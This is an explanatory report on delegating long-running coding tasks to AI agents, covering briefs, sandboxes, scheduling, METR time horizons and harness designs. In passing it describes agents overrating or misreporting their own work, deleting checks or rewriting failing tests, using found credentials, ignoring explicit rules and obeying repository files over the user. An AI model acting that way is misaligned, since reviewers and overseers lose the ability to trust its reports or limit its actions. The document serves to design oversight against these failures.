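# Handing long-running tasks to AI agents: background runs, heartbeats and the review of agent pull requests

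## What it means to hand a task to a background agent

Software developers now give AI systems whole tasks as well as single questions. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug or moving a program from one library to another, and an agent works on it for minutes, hours or sometimes days. An agent is a language model that calls tools such as a shell, an editor or a browser in a loop until it judges the task done. Its work is called a background run when the person who assigned the task isn't following the steps. At the end, the developer reviews the result, which is usually a proposed code change but sometimes a written investigation or the results of an evaluation.

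### The parts of a run

In an invented example, a team of six engineers maintains a billing service, which calculates what each customer owes and when. The service uses an old date-handling library in 40 files, and the team wants to replace it with a newer one. A skilled engineer would need about eight hours for the job, much of it repetitive, and the team decides to give it to an agent.

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies the model's tools, stores its state and starts or resumes its sessions. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and adds the contents to the model's next input. When the model outputs an edit, the harness applies it. This cycle repeats many times.

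The input is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Forty files of billing code plus the output of every test run may not fit, so a long job often spreads over several sessions, each a continuous stretch of the agent's work with its own history. A new session starts blank, as Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents*, so the harness has to carry over the plan and progress notes from the previous one.

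The agent in the example works on a copy of the billing service inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. It needs the source code and the tests but not the customers' card numbers or the password to the live database, so a sensible team keeps those two out of the sandbox.

When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that other people review before it joins the main code. An agent pull request is one whose code an agent wrote, whoever asked for it. Reviewers see every line the agent added or removed in the 40 files. Opening the pull request also starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on every proposed change. Some parts of a codebase have a code owner, who must approve any change to that part. If the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the pull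 request, which means accepting it into the main code, and the service starts using the new library to work out real customers' dates.

### Approving steps or judging a result

Developers can also approve an agent's work step by step. The harness shows a permission prompt before each command or edit and waits for a yes or a no. If the date-library job takes only three actions for each of its 40 files (reading it, changing it and running its tests), the developer has to answer 120 prompts, plus more for any corrections. The developer can stop a bad step before it happens, but has to stay at the keyboard for the whole job. Each prompt also shows only a small piece of the work, so the developer learns little from it about whether the 40 files are still consistent with one another.

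The agent also spends much of its time idle. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of its own workforce. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. Elapsed time presumably includes lunch breaks and nights, so the figure doesn't measure how long people take to make a decision, but the waiting explains why developers want agents that ask less often.

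When a person hands over a whole task, they exercise judgment only before the run, when they write the brief, and after it, when they review the result. The brief is a written statement of the goal, the limits, the form of the result, and the acceptance criteria, which are conditions that a finished task must meet and that someone other than the agent can check. The person gives up the chance to say no during the run. If the agent misreads the brief in the first ten minutes, the error can spread through all 40 files before anyone sees it. Corrections that an engineer used to make on the spot now have to be anticipated in the brief or wait for the review.

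A whole job then goes through these stages:

1. Brief: someone picks a suitable task and writes down what the agent should do and how others will know that it is done.
2. Run: the agent works in its sandbox, over one session or many.
3. Heartbeat: during the run, a regular signal shows that the process is alive, or a scheduled wake-up has the agent check whether anything needs attention. People use the word for both.
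4. Monitoring: also during the run, a person or another model watches what the agent does and can stop it.
5. Review: people, automated reviewers or both check the result against the brief.
6. Merge: the change joins the main code.

Teams use agents both interactively and in the background. Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told Simon Willison that her colleagues still use it interactively for their most complex tasks and leave jobs such as routine bug reports to agents that start automatically (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

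### How the practice arose

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Wu told Willison that back then she watched everything the agent tried to do. She read each permission prompt carefully and often refused, asking whether the agent had checked a particular file. That August, Anthropic studied how its own engineers worked with Claude. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reported that they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones.

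The first longer runs were demonstrations. In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic claimed more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests of a Claude Sonnet model, and Osmani mentions one run that produced a workplace chat application of 11,000 lines. Ordinary runs were much shorter. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how long Claude Code works in interactive sessions before it hands back to the user. The length that only one such turn in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January. The rise did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suggested that better models were not the whole explanation and that experienced users had been learning to trust the tool.

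Meanwhile, some of the work moved off the developer's machine. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, offers background agents that run on its maker's servers, so an eight-hour refactoring job keeps running after the developer closes their laptop. Each agent works in its own isolated copy of the code and returns its changes as a pull request, as Osmani described in April 2026. The developer can start a task locally, move it to the cloud if it will take a while, and check on it later from a phone. Pull requests suited this well because teams already used them to review colleagues' work without having watched them write it.

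Permission prompts did not suit background runs, because an agent that stops for approval at midnight waits until morning. Anthropic's auto mode instead passes the decision to a classifier, a model that screens actions for destructive effects and prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in text the agent will read). Thariq Shihipar, Wu's colleague, joked to Willison that he could no longer remember pressing "yes" and "allow".

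Next, agents began to work without a person starting each run. At a developer conference in May 2026, Anthropic demonstrated routines, which launch an agent on a schedule, after an event on the code-hosting site GitHub, or when another program calls them. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* also describes a bot that helps maintain Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. The bot tries to reproduce every issue that users report, and opens a pull request only once it has a test that fails on the old version of Bun and passes on the repaired one. By July, Anthropic had launched Claude Tag, an agent that works in a team's Slack channels. A team can tell it once to watch a channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each and notify the engineer who last changed that code, and it keeps doing so for as long as the channel exists.

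It is harder to tell how far this has spread outside the companies that sell the tools. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, but that activity could be one small commit or a whole background run.

### How much code agents write

The best-known figures come from AI companies describing themselves. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, as Ghosh (2026) reported in June in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*. The newest figure, more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September, comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also said in the filing that the daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024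 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

The step from 80% to 90% does not establish a trend. Anthropic, which sells the agent whose output it is counting, did not define "contribution" in the prospectus, so it could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes. The company also did not state how much of the code went into use without human edits. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports both omissions, along with Anthropic's own warning that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics.

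Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, all of it subject to engineers' approval. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by Sonar, a company that makes code-checking software, estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Both figures appear in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Sonar's figure is lower even though it also counts AI-assisted code, but it relies on people's guesses about their own work and covers an earlier period.

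None of these percentages measures background runs, because they count code that an engineer got from Claude one prompt at a time as well as code from an overnight run. Wu's figure comes closer. In July 2026 she told Willison that Claude Tag landed 65% of the pull requests of Anthropic's product engineering team. She was speaking only of that team, and even there people often steer the agent together in the Slack channel, so we can't assume that all of those pull requests came from unattended work.

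In March 2026 the total hours worked by Anthropic's agents passed those of its human employees, according to the company's workforce study. By August the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the people directing them, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which also reports that code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic's researchers also compared 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who did not during the same period, and found that the amount of code rose sharply after adoption. The engineers who adopted agents early may well have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers also cautioned that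 more code is not necessarily better code, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

Pichai has since dropped the percentage, saying in October 2026 that it was no longer a meaningful measure because AI is now involved in nearly every line that Google ships. He instead cited results from Google's first four weeks of using Argon, a coding agent it has deployed internally. Submitted code changes rose by 30%, and rollbacks, which are changes that engineers had to reverse, fell by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* rightly cautions that the figures do not establish how much of the improvement is due to AI, or whether it will last. Rollbacks are still a better measure than lines because they capture some failures, but they miss mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, and four weeks leaves little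 time to notice them.

### What people still have to catch

An agent can finish the date-library job, report success and be wrong. Some libraries take one month after January 31 to be the last day of February, while others roll over into March. If the old and new libraries differ on this, some customers will get their invoices on the wrong day, and the tests will still pass unless one of them covers this case. The agent's own report is weak evidence that the work is correct, so a person or another system has to check it. Osmani warns that models tend to grade their own work too generously and report that they are done more often than they should.

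An agent can also produce a correct pull request in a run where it did something nobody had authorized, such as using a password it found in a configuration file. The changed lines will not show this, so catching it depends on limits on the agent and on watching the run.

Handing tasks to an agent may also weaken a team's knowledge of its own system. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews for a study published in December 2025. Some staff said they now asked Claude the questions they used to ask colleagues, and one said junior people came with questions less often. Shibu reported that many feared losing the deeper skills of writing and critiquing code, though no one measured whether they had. Reviewers of agent work need to be able to critique code, and engineers have mostly learned to do that by writing code themselves.

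The six engineers remain responsible for the billing service, no matter who wrote the code. If a customer disputes an invoice date a year from now, one of them will have to explain how the service calculated it. An engineer who had replaced the library by hand would have learned that during the eight hours. When an agent does the work, the review may be the only time anyone on the team reads the new code closely.

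## Choosing the task and writing the brief

A task suits a background agent if someone can check the result without redoing the work, the team can undo a mistake, and someone can write down where the job begins and ends. It must also involve no decision that only its owner can make, such as what a customer ought to pay.

Companies that sell agents give similar advice. OpenHands' *How to Use Background Agents to Offload Coding Tasks Asynchronously* recommends mechanical, repeatable jobs, such as updating the packages a program uses. It warns against jobs that need live product judgment or depend on rules missing from the ticket.

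### Code changes, investigations and evaluations

The billing team can check the date-library job unusually well because they can run the old and new code on last year's invoices and compare the dates. The scope is also easy to write down because the team can list the 40 files.

Undoing a mistake is harder. An engineer can reverse a merge in minutes, but the team can't recall an invoice once a customer has it. A mistake is easy to undo only until the next invoices go out, so the team should merge the change just after a billing run.

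The job's owner also has to decide which date customers get if the two libraries treat January 31 differently. The answer depends on contracts that the agent hasn't seen, and an agent that runs into the question overnight may simply pick a date. The team therefore decides beforehand that every invoice date stays as it is.

A job that meets all four conditions may need very little explanation. In Sentry's *Shipping Features Without Writing Code*, an engineer at the error-monitoring company describes asking Cursor's background agent to extend an existing feature to C#, a language the engineer didn't know. The request was two sentences and a link to an old pull request that had added another language. The agent returned a working version with tests. The engineer credits the narrow scope, the earlier version to copy, the existing tests and the fact that the feature was far from core business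 logic. This is only one success, and the same engineer had usually found writing a prompt harder than doing the task. Invoice dates are core business logic, so the six engineers need a fuller brief.

Whether to give an agent an investigation depends on the question. If the billing team wants to know why some March invoices went out a day late, an agent can find the faulty line of code and an engineer can confirm the answer by reproducing the fault. But the people who run the company should decide whether to bill weekly instead of monthly, however good the agent's analysis is.

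Open-ended research is harder to hand over because checking the answer takes so much expertise. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial in which researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of credit and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings. The trial covered only two cases, and the judges knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing. But the judges had spent months on the same questions, and few teams could spare such people to check an agent's work.

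An evaluation measures how well a system, usually an AI model, performs a set of tasks. Running an existing evaluation on a new model suits an agent because the tasks and scoring are fixed and an engineer can rerun a sample. If the sandbox keeps the agent away from real systems, a failed run wastes only computing time. Someone still has to check that the agent didn't cheat to get its score.

Designing a new evaluation is harder to delegate, because it requires judging what is worth measuring. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked models to design evaluations, its own researchers scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

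### How long a task an agent can finish

A task can meet all four conditions and still be too hard for the agent. METR tries to measure this limit with the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

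The curve has a simple form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which AXRP's episode 47 (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, rounds to 4 hours 50. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Fitting the curve to those two points gives a b of about 0.58 and a 43% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

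A developer who read "nearly five hours" and handed over four-hour jobs should have expected almost half of them to fail. Keeping failures to one in five would have meant handing over only jobs shorter than half an hour.

Newer models do much better. In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had doubled the number of long tasks in January, but even then only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Ramez Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the horizons were exactly 16 and four hours, the model would have a two-in-three chance of completing an eight-hour task. Newsroom America reported that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks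 in November, and that models were still weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

Even an accurate 50% figure misleads someone with a real job to hand over. The professionals METR hires are new to each task. The billing team's engineers know their own code, so a job that takes them eight hours would take METR's professionals longer, and METR would count it as a harder task. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

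GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed job will therefore often produce another failure, and a team gains more by keeping a record of the kinds of job its agent fails at.

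Splitting a job up helps less than it seems to. The date-library job averages about 12 minutes a file, well within the time horizons of current models. But if the agent had a 99% chance of getting each file right, independently of the others, it would have only a 67% chance of getting all 40 right. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute tasks are about as difficult for AI systems as 30-minute tasks, so splitting half-hour pieces further probably gains little.

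The horizon estimates are rough. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a model with an estimated horizon of 16 hours could really have one of about 7 or 37 hours.

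### Success on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how well their own agents do the work employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Nobody is there to intervene in a background run, so agents working alone would presumably have failed many of those tasks.

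A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents succeeded on their own. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. For tasks of two to four hours, it reached 46%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated, so better agents may not explain all of the improvement.

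The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A billing team can't predict its own success rate from these numbers, but they are a good reason to try an agent on a few files first.

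Naam estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on such work when the task would take a person about nine minutes at Google, or 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and it relies on human times that OpenAI estimated rather than measured. Even so, these uncertainties could not easily account for the large gap between minutes here and hours on METR's tasks.

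### When handing over saves time

What success rate does the billing team need to beat the eight hours of doing the job by hand? Suppose that writing the brief and reviewing the result take two hours, and that an engineer redoes the whole job by hand if the review finds a failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected human time in hours is

2 + (1 − p) × 8

At p = 0.5 this comes to six hours, which saves two hours. The team breaks even at p = 0.25, so handing over the task looks attractive even with an unreliable agent.

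That calculation assumes that the review catches every failure. TechRadar notes that tasks which look complete can contain mistakes that people then have to correct. Suppose the review misses one failure in five, and that each miss costs the team 40 hours of reissuing invoices, answering customers and finding the fault. The expected time becomes

2 + (1 − p) × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 40) = 2 + (1 − p) × 14.4

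| Chance that the agent succeeds | Expected hours if review catches every failure | Expected hours if review misses one in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| 35% | 7.2 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.9 |

The break-even success rate has risen from 25% to about 58%, so at 50% handing the job over now takes more time on average than doing it by hand. At OpenAI's figure of 35% for unaided tasks of four to eight hours, the team would lose more than three hours on average.

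The quality of the review matters as much as that of the agent. If the agent succeeds half the time, the team breaks even when the review misses one failure in eight. An extra hour of human work to prepare tests or steer the agent raises the break-even point from 58% to about 65%.

All these inputs are invented, and a real team would have to estimate its own. The formula underestimates the value of delegating when an engineer can repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. It overestimates that value by leaving out the cost of the agent, which can be large. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices.

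### A good brief and a poor one

A poor brief for the job might read: "Move the billing service to the new date library. Make sure everything still works and the tests pass." A colleague who had worked on the service for years could probably manage with that. An agent starts without that colleague's knowledge, so the team has to put it in the brief.

| Line | Good brief | What happens without it |
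| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Replace the old date library with the new one, because the old one no longer gets security fixes. Every invoice date must stay exactly as it is now. | The agent accepts the new library's dates as correct, and some customers get their invoices on a different day. |
| Files in and out of scope | Change only the 40 files on the attached list, and add tests where needed. Leave the payments code alone, because another team is rewriting it this month. | The agent follows a function into the payments code, and its edits collide with the other team's. |
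| Acceptance criteria | No listed file uses the old library. All existing tests and the new month-end tests pass. The comparison script finds no changed dates in last year's invoices. | The agent stops when the existing tests pass, although none of them covers January 31. |
| Actions that need permission | Ask before adding any other package, editing an existing test or changing a function that other services call. | The agent rewrites a failing test to match the wrong date, or breaks another service. |
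| When to stop and ask | If you can't reproduce an old date with the new library, leave that file unchanged, write down the question and continue with the rest. Stop if this happens in more than five files. | The agent guesses and repeats the guess across the service, or it stops at the first puzzle and waits all night. |
| Evidence to return | Open a pull request that lists the changed files, the test commands with their full output, the comparison results and any question left open. | The reviewers get a claim that everything works, and spend their time finding out whether it does. |

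For the acceptance criteria to work, someone on the team has to write the month-end tests and the comparison script before the run, and put last year's invoice dates in the sandbox without the customers' details. OpenHands also advises teams to cover code with tests before an agent works on it, because the agent uses failing tests to correct its own work. The company warns that without tests, an agent can return broken code that looks convincing.

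The brief should also have only one goal. If it adds "and tidy up the error messages while you're in there", reviewers have to separate harmless wording changes from changes to dates. OpenHands warns that bundled requests are more likely to fill the context window or come back half finished. It adds that a pull request that strays from its brief can take longer to review than the code would have taken to write.

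### When the repository contradicts the brief

An agent usually reads other instructions besides the brief. Many repositories (the folders that hold a project's code and history) contain files of advice for agents, as well as older guidelines written for people. The harness may load some of these automatically, and the agent may find others as it works.

Suppose someone on the billing team wrote "Use the old date library for all date handling" in the repository's instruction file two years ago, when that was good advice. An agent that reads this alongside a brief asking for a new library might keep the old one in a few places, or install both and convert dates between them. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that such conflicts, for instance between the tool's standing instructions and a user's later request, can be extremely confusing to the model.

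The team therefore needs to state in the brief which instruction takes priority. For example, it could say: "For date handling, follow this brief over any file in the repository. For everything else, follow the repository's files, and list any other conflict in the pull request." A rule that the brief always takes priority would be simpler, but the instruction file probably also explains how to run the tests and name new functions, and a careless phrase in the brief could override those instructions.

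The team should also add the instruction file to the list of files to change. Otherwise the next agent will read the old rule and may bring the old library back. These steps don't guarantee that an agent will obey its user, since an agent has been known to follow a repository's instructions instead.

### Context in the brief, hard limits outside it

The Claude Code team has been cutting instructions rather than adding a prohibition for every mistake an agent might make. Shihipar told Willison that for the newest models the team had cut the tool's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task, by 80%. The team removed examples and hard constraints and tried to supply more context instead.

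His colleague Cat Wu described an instruction to always verify changes to a user interface, which made sense for most changes but not for a quick correction to the wording. She recommends looking for ways a well-intentioned person could misread an instruction, and softening it until it holds in every case. Older Claude models still get the full prompt, so a team using a cheaper or older model shouldn't assume that a shorter brief will work as well.

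OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6. In a passage quoted by Willison, it reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests and cut the amount of text the model processed by 41–66%. These results concern standing instructions that apply to every task. A brief can be more specific because it covers one job, and the Sentry engineer's link to an old pull request was an example that plainly helped.

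For the billing team, adding context mostly means explaining the reasons for its instructions. "Leave the payments code alone" doesn't tell an agent to avoid changing the functions that code calls. If the agent also knows that another team is rewriting the payments code, it has a reason to leave those functions alone too.

If a limit must hold even when the agent misreads or disregards the brief, the systems around the agent should enforce it. AI as Normal Technology reported that the agents in the open-ended research trial ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend exploring and how long their papers could be. Anthropic's auto mode checks actions against what the user asked for, so it can block an upload of code if the user wrote "don't push", though Wu concedes that it doesn't catch everything. Anthropic also offers credential injection, in which a separate system adds a password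 to the agent's outgoing request, so the agent can use a service without holding the password.

The sandbox contains no card numbers, so the brief doesn't have to mention them. The billing team makes the team rewriting the payments code the code owner for it, so that team must approve any edit the agent makes there.

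## Running in the background for hours or days

The billing team now has to decide where its agent will run. If an engineer starts the job on a laptop in the evening and then closes the lid, the agent stops.

### Where an agent can run

Claude Code can run in a terminal, in a desktop application or on Anthropic's servers. In a terminal, the agent works with the files and programs on the user's computer. It can repeat a prompt at intervals, but only while the session stays open.

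The desktop application can start work on a schedule. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks the schedule every minute and opens a new session when a task is due, as long as the application is open and the computer is awake. If the computer sleeps through six daily runs, the application makes up only one of them, and does so when the computer wakes. A task set for nine in the morning may therefore start at eleven at night.

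Anthropic's routines, which it demonstrated in May 2026 and has since renamed cloud scheduled tasks, run on its servers and continue when the developer's computer is off. For example, a monitoring tool can send the agent an error message, and the agent can look through recent commits and open a draft pull request with a fix. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, *Automate work with routines*, each GitHub event starts its own session. Two updates to the same pull request therefore produce two independent runs.

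| Place | What can start a run | What can stop or prevent it | What the agent can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal | A person, or a repeating prompt in an open session | Closing the session; the computer sleeping or shutting down | Files and tools on the developer's computer |
| Desktop application | A person or a schedule | Closing the application; the computer sleeping; an unanswered permission prompt | A chosen local folder, including uncommitted changes, and local tools |
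| Provider's cloud | A person, a schedule, an API call or a GitHub event | Pausing the task; reaching the account's usage limits; a fault in the provider's service | A fresh copy of the chosen repositories, permitted websites and connected services |

The cloud suits the billing team's overnight job, but the agent there works from a fresh copy of the repository, which contains only what the team has committed. If the month-end tests and the comparison script are only on one engineer's laptop, the agent won't have them. By default, the agent can download packages such as the new date library but can't reach most other sites, including the team's own services.

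The default for connected services is much looser. A cloud run can use every service the engineer has linked to their account, such as Slack or an issue tracker, and can write to those services under the engineer's name without asking. The date-library job needs none of them, so the team removes them all.

A green mark next to an overnight run means only that the session started and ended without an infrastructure error. The agent may still have failed at the task, and someone has to open the run to find out.

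### Separate copies for parallel agents

Several agents can share a job, but they get in each other's way if they edit the same folder. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes this happening while agents were translating Bun into the programming language Rust. About two minutes in, one agent ran a command that sets uncommitted changes aside. Another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran one that discards uncommitted changes.

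The usual solution is a worktree, a feature of the version-control program Git. Each worktree is a separate folder with its own branch, or line of changes, and all of them share one project history. An agent can leave a file half edited in its own worktree without breaking another agent's tests. The desktop application offers worktrees as an option for scheduled tasks.

Bun's repository was so large that giving every agent its own worktree would have filled the disk. Sumner instead used four worktrees with 16 agents in each, and told the agents never to run the commands that had caused problems. Agents in separate worktrees also still share one machine. One slow search froze the disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times when it ran out of space.

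The billing team has little reason to use more than one agent for 40 files. Two agents in separate worktrees might each find the January 31 problem and solve it differently, and nobody would notice until the team merged the agents' changes.

### How long runs go wrong

An agent in the cloud can work all night, but its context window is still limited. On the blog slhck.info (2026), a developer writes that Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can keep going far longer than the developer would have expected a year earlier. The developer still can't give a whole project to one session and come back later. Models can suffer from what developers call context rot, where they get worse at using information long before the window is full, especially when the relevant detail is surrounded by a lot of distracting text.

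A harness can deal with a full context window in two ways. Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and continues the same session. A context reset starts a new session that contains only the notes the agent saved from the last one.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) reported that even Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best coding model at the time, could not build a production-quality web application from a one-line request with compaction alone. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spend a long time getting the basic application working again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would often see that much of the work existed and declare the job finished.

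Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish, according to an outside summary of the post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. For example, a button can appear on the screen but do nothing when clicked.

Some models also began wrapping up work early when they estimated that their context window was nearly full, which Anthropic's engineers called "context anxiety". Anthropic found this so pronounced in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction didn't help enough. The model did better when the harness cleared the window and started a fresh session.

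### Setup scripts, feature lists and progress files

Anthropic's solution in November 2025 was to keep the project's state in files instead of in the conversation. In the first session, which has a special prompt, the agent writes a script that gets the project running, a list of everything the finished product must do, and a progress file, then makes a first commit. It doesn't build any of the product in that session. For a copy of Anthropic's chat application, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing.

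Every later session follows the same procedure, which two Anthropic engineers, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, set out step by step:

1. Find the working folder and read the progress file.
2. Run the setup script and a quick test, to make sure the project works before changing it.
3. Choose exactly one feature that still fails.
4. Build it and try it out in the running application.
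5. If it works, commit the code, mark the feature as passing and record what happened.
6. If any features remain, end the session and let the harness start a new one.

Each step deals with one of the earlier failures. Working on one feature per session keeps the agent from attempting everything at once, and a list full of failing entries makes it harder for the agent to conclude that the project is finished. The quick test at the start of each session keeps the agent from building on something the previous session broke.

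In the billing example, the first session divides the 40 files into ten groups of four and adds an eleventh item for the repository's instruction file and a final check. After the second session, part of the feature list might look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "item": 1,
    "description": "Due dates: due_dates.py, terms.py, grace.py, reminders.py",
    "checks": "Old library gone; all tests pass; no changed invoice dates",
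    "passes": true
  },
  {
    "item": 2,
    "description": "Renewals: renewals.py, trials.py, pauses.py, upgrades.py",
    "checks": "Old library gone; all tests pass; no changed invoice dates",
    "passes": false
  }
]
```

The progress file tells the next session what the list can't:

```text
Session 1: setup
- setup.sh installs both date libraries and runs the tests.
- All tests pass on the old library.
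- Wrote 11 items, all marked as failing.

Session 2: item 1, due dates
- First attempt failed. For January 31 plus one month, the old
  library gives February 28 and the new one gives March 3.
- Added add_month() to due_dates.py, which gives February 28.
- All tests pass. Comparison script: no changed dates. Committed.
- Next: item 2. Reuse add_month(); do not write a second version.
```

Without the last line, the third session might solve the same problem differently, and the service could end up with ten slightly different rules for adding a month. The team should have the agent remove these working files before it opens the pull request, since they aren't part of the change.

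The method is slow. The *autonomous coding* package, which follows the same pattern, writes 200 test cases in its first session, and each later session takes five to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, the full list would take 17 to 50 hours.

The files also don't stop an agent from deleting an inconvenient check or marking a broken feature as passing. Anthropic chose JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. JR Academy recommends making the list of end-to-end checks immutable. The billing team can go further because a program can run all its checks. The harness can run them and set the "passes" value, so the agent never decides whether its own work passes.

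### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Many jobs have no comparison script, and agents grade their own work too generously. Anthropic found this generosity was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether a page looks good, but agents also overrated work that software can test.

In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness in which a separate agent judges the work. The company found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work, although the evaluator also tends to be generous towards text and code from other models. Its criticism gives the agent building the software something definite to fix.

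The design uses three agents:

- The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full description of the product. It leaves out most technical detail, because a wrong decision at this stage would spread through everything built afterwards.
- The generator builds the product one feature at a time.
- The evaluator uses the running application as a person would, clicking through it in a browser, and also checks what it has stored in its database.

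Before the generator writes any code for a feature, it proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator can object that the tests are weak or the scope is too large, and the two exchange files until they agree. One agreement, for the level editor in a game-making program, had 27 criteria. The evaluator grades the finished work against the agreement and scores it on product depth, function, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the generator gets the work back with a description of what went wrong.

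Anthropic had to adjust the evaluator before it did this well. Early versions found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. They also tested only the obvious paths. The engineer who built the harness read the evaluator's logs for judgments he disagreed with and changed its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading seemed reasonable. For design work, he also gave it examples with detailed scores. The wording of the criteria affected the results too, and a phrase about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards one particular look.

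The evaluator works better without the generator's reasoning. Prabaker and Wilson report that the team tried sharing it but preferred a short, structured handover, because the evaluator may otherwise pick up the generator's mistaken confidence.

Anthropic tested the harness by asking for a retro video game maker. A single agent using Opus 4.5 produced something that looked plausible, but the characters didn't respond to key presses. The full harness, with the same model and request, produced a playable game, though its physics were rough and one wall was too high to jump over. That run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

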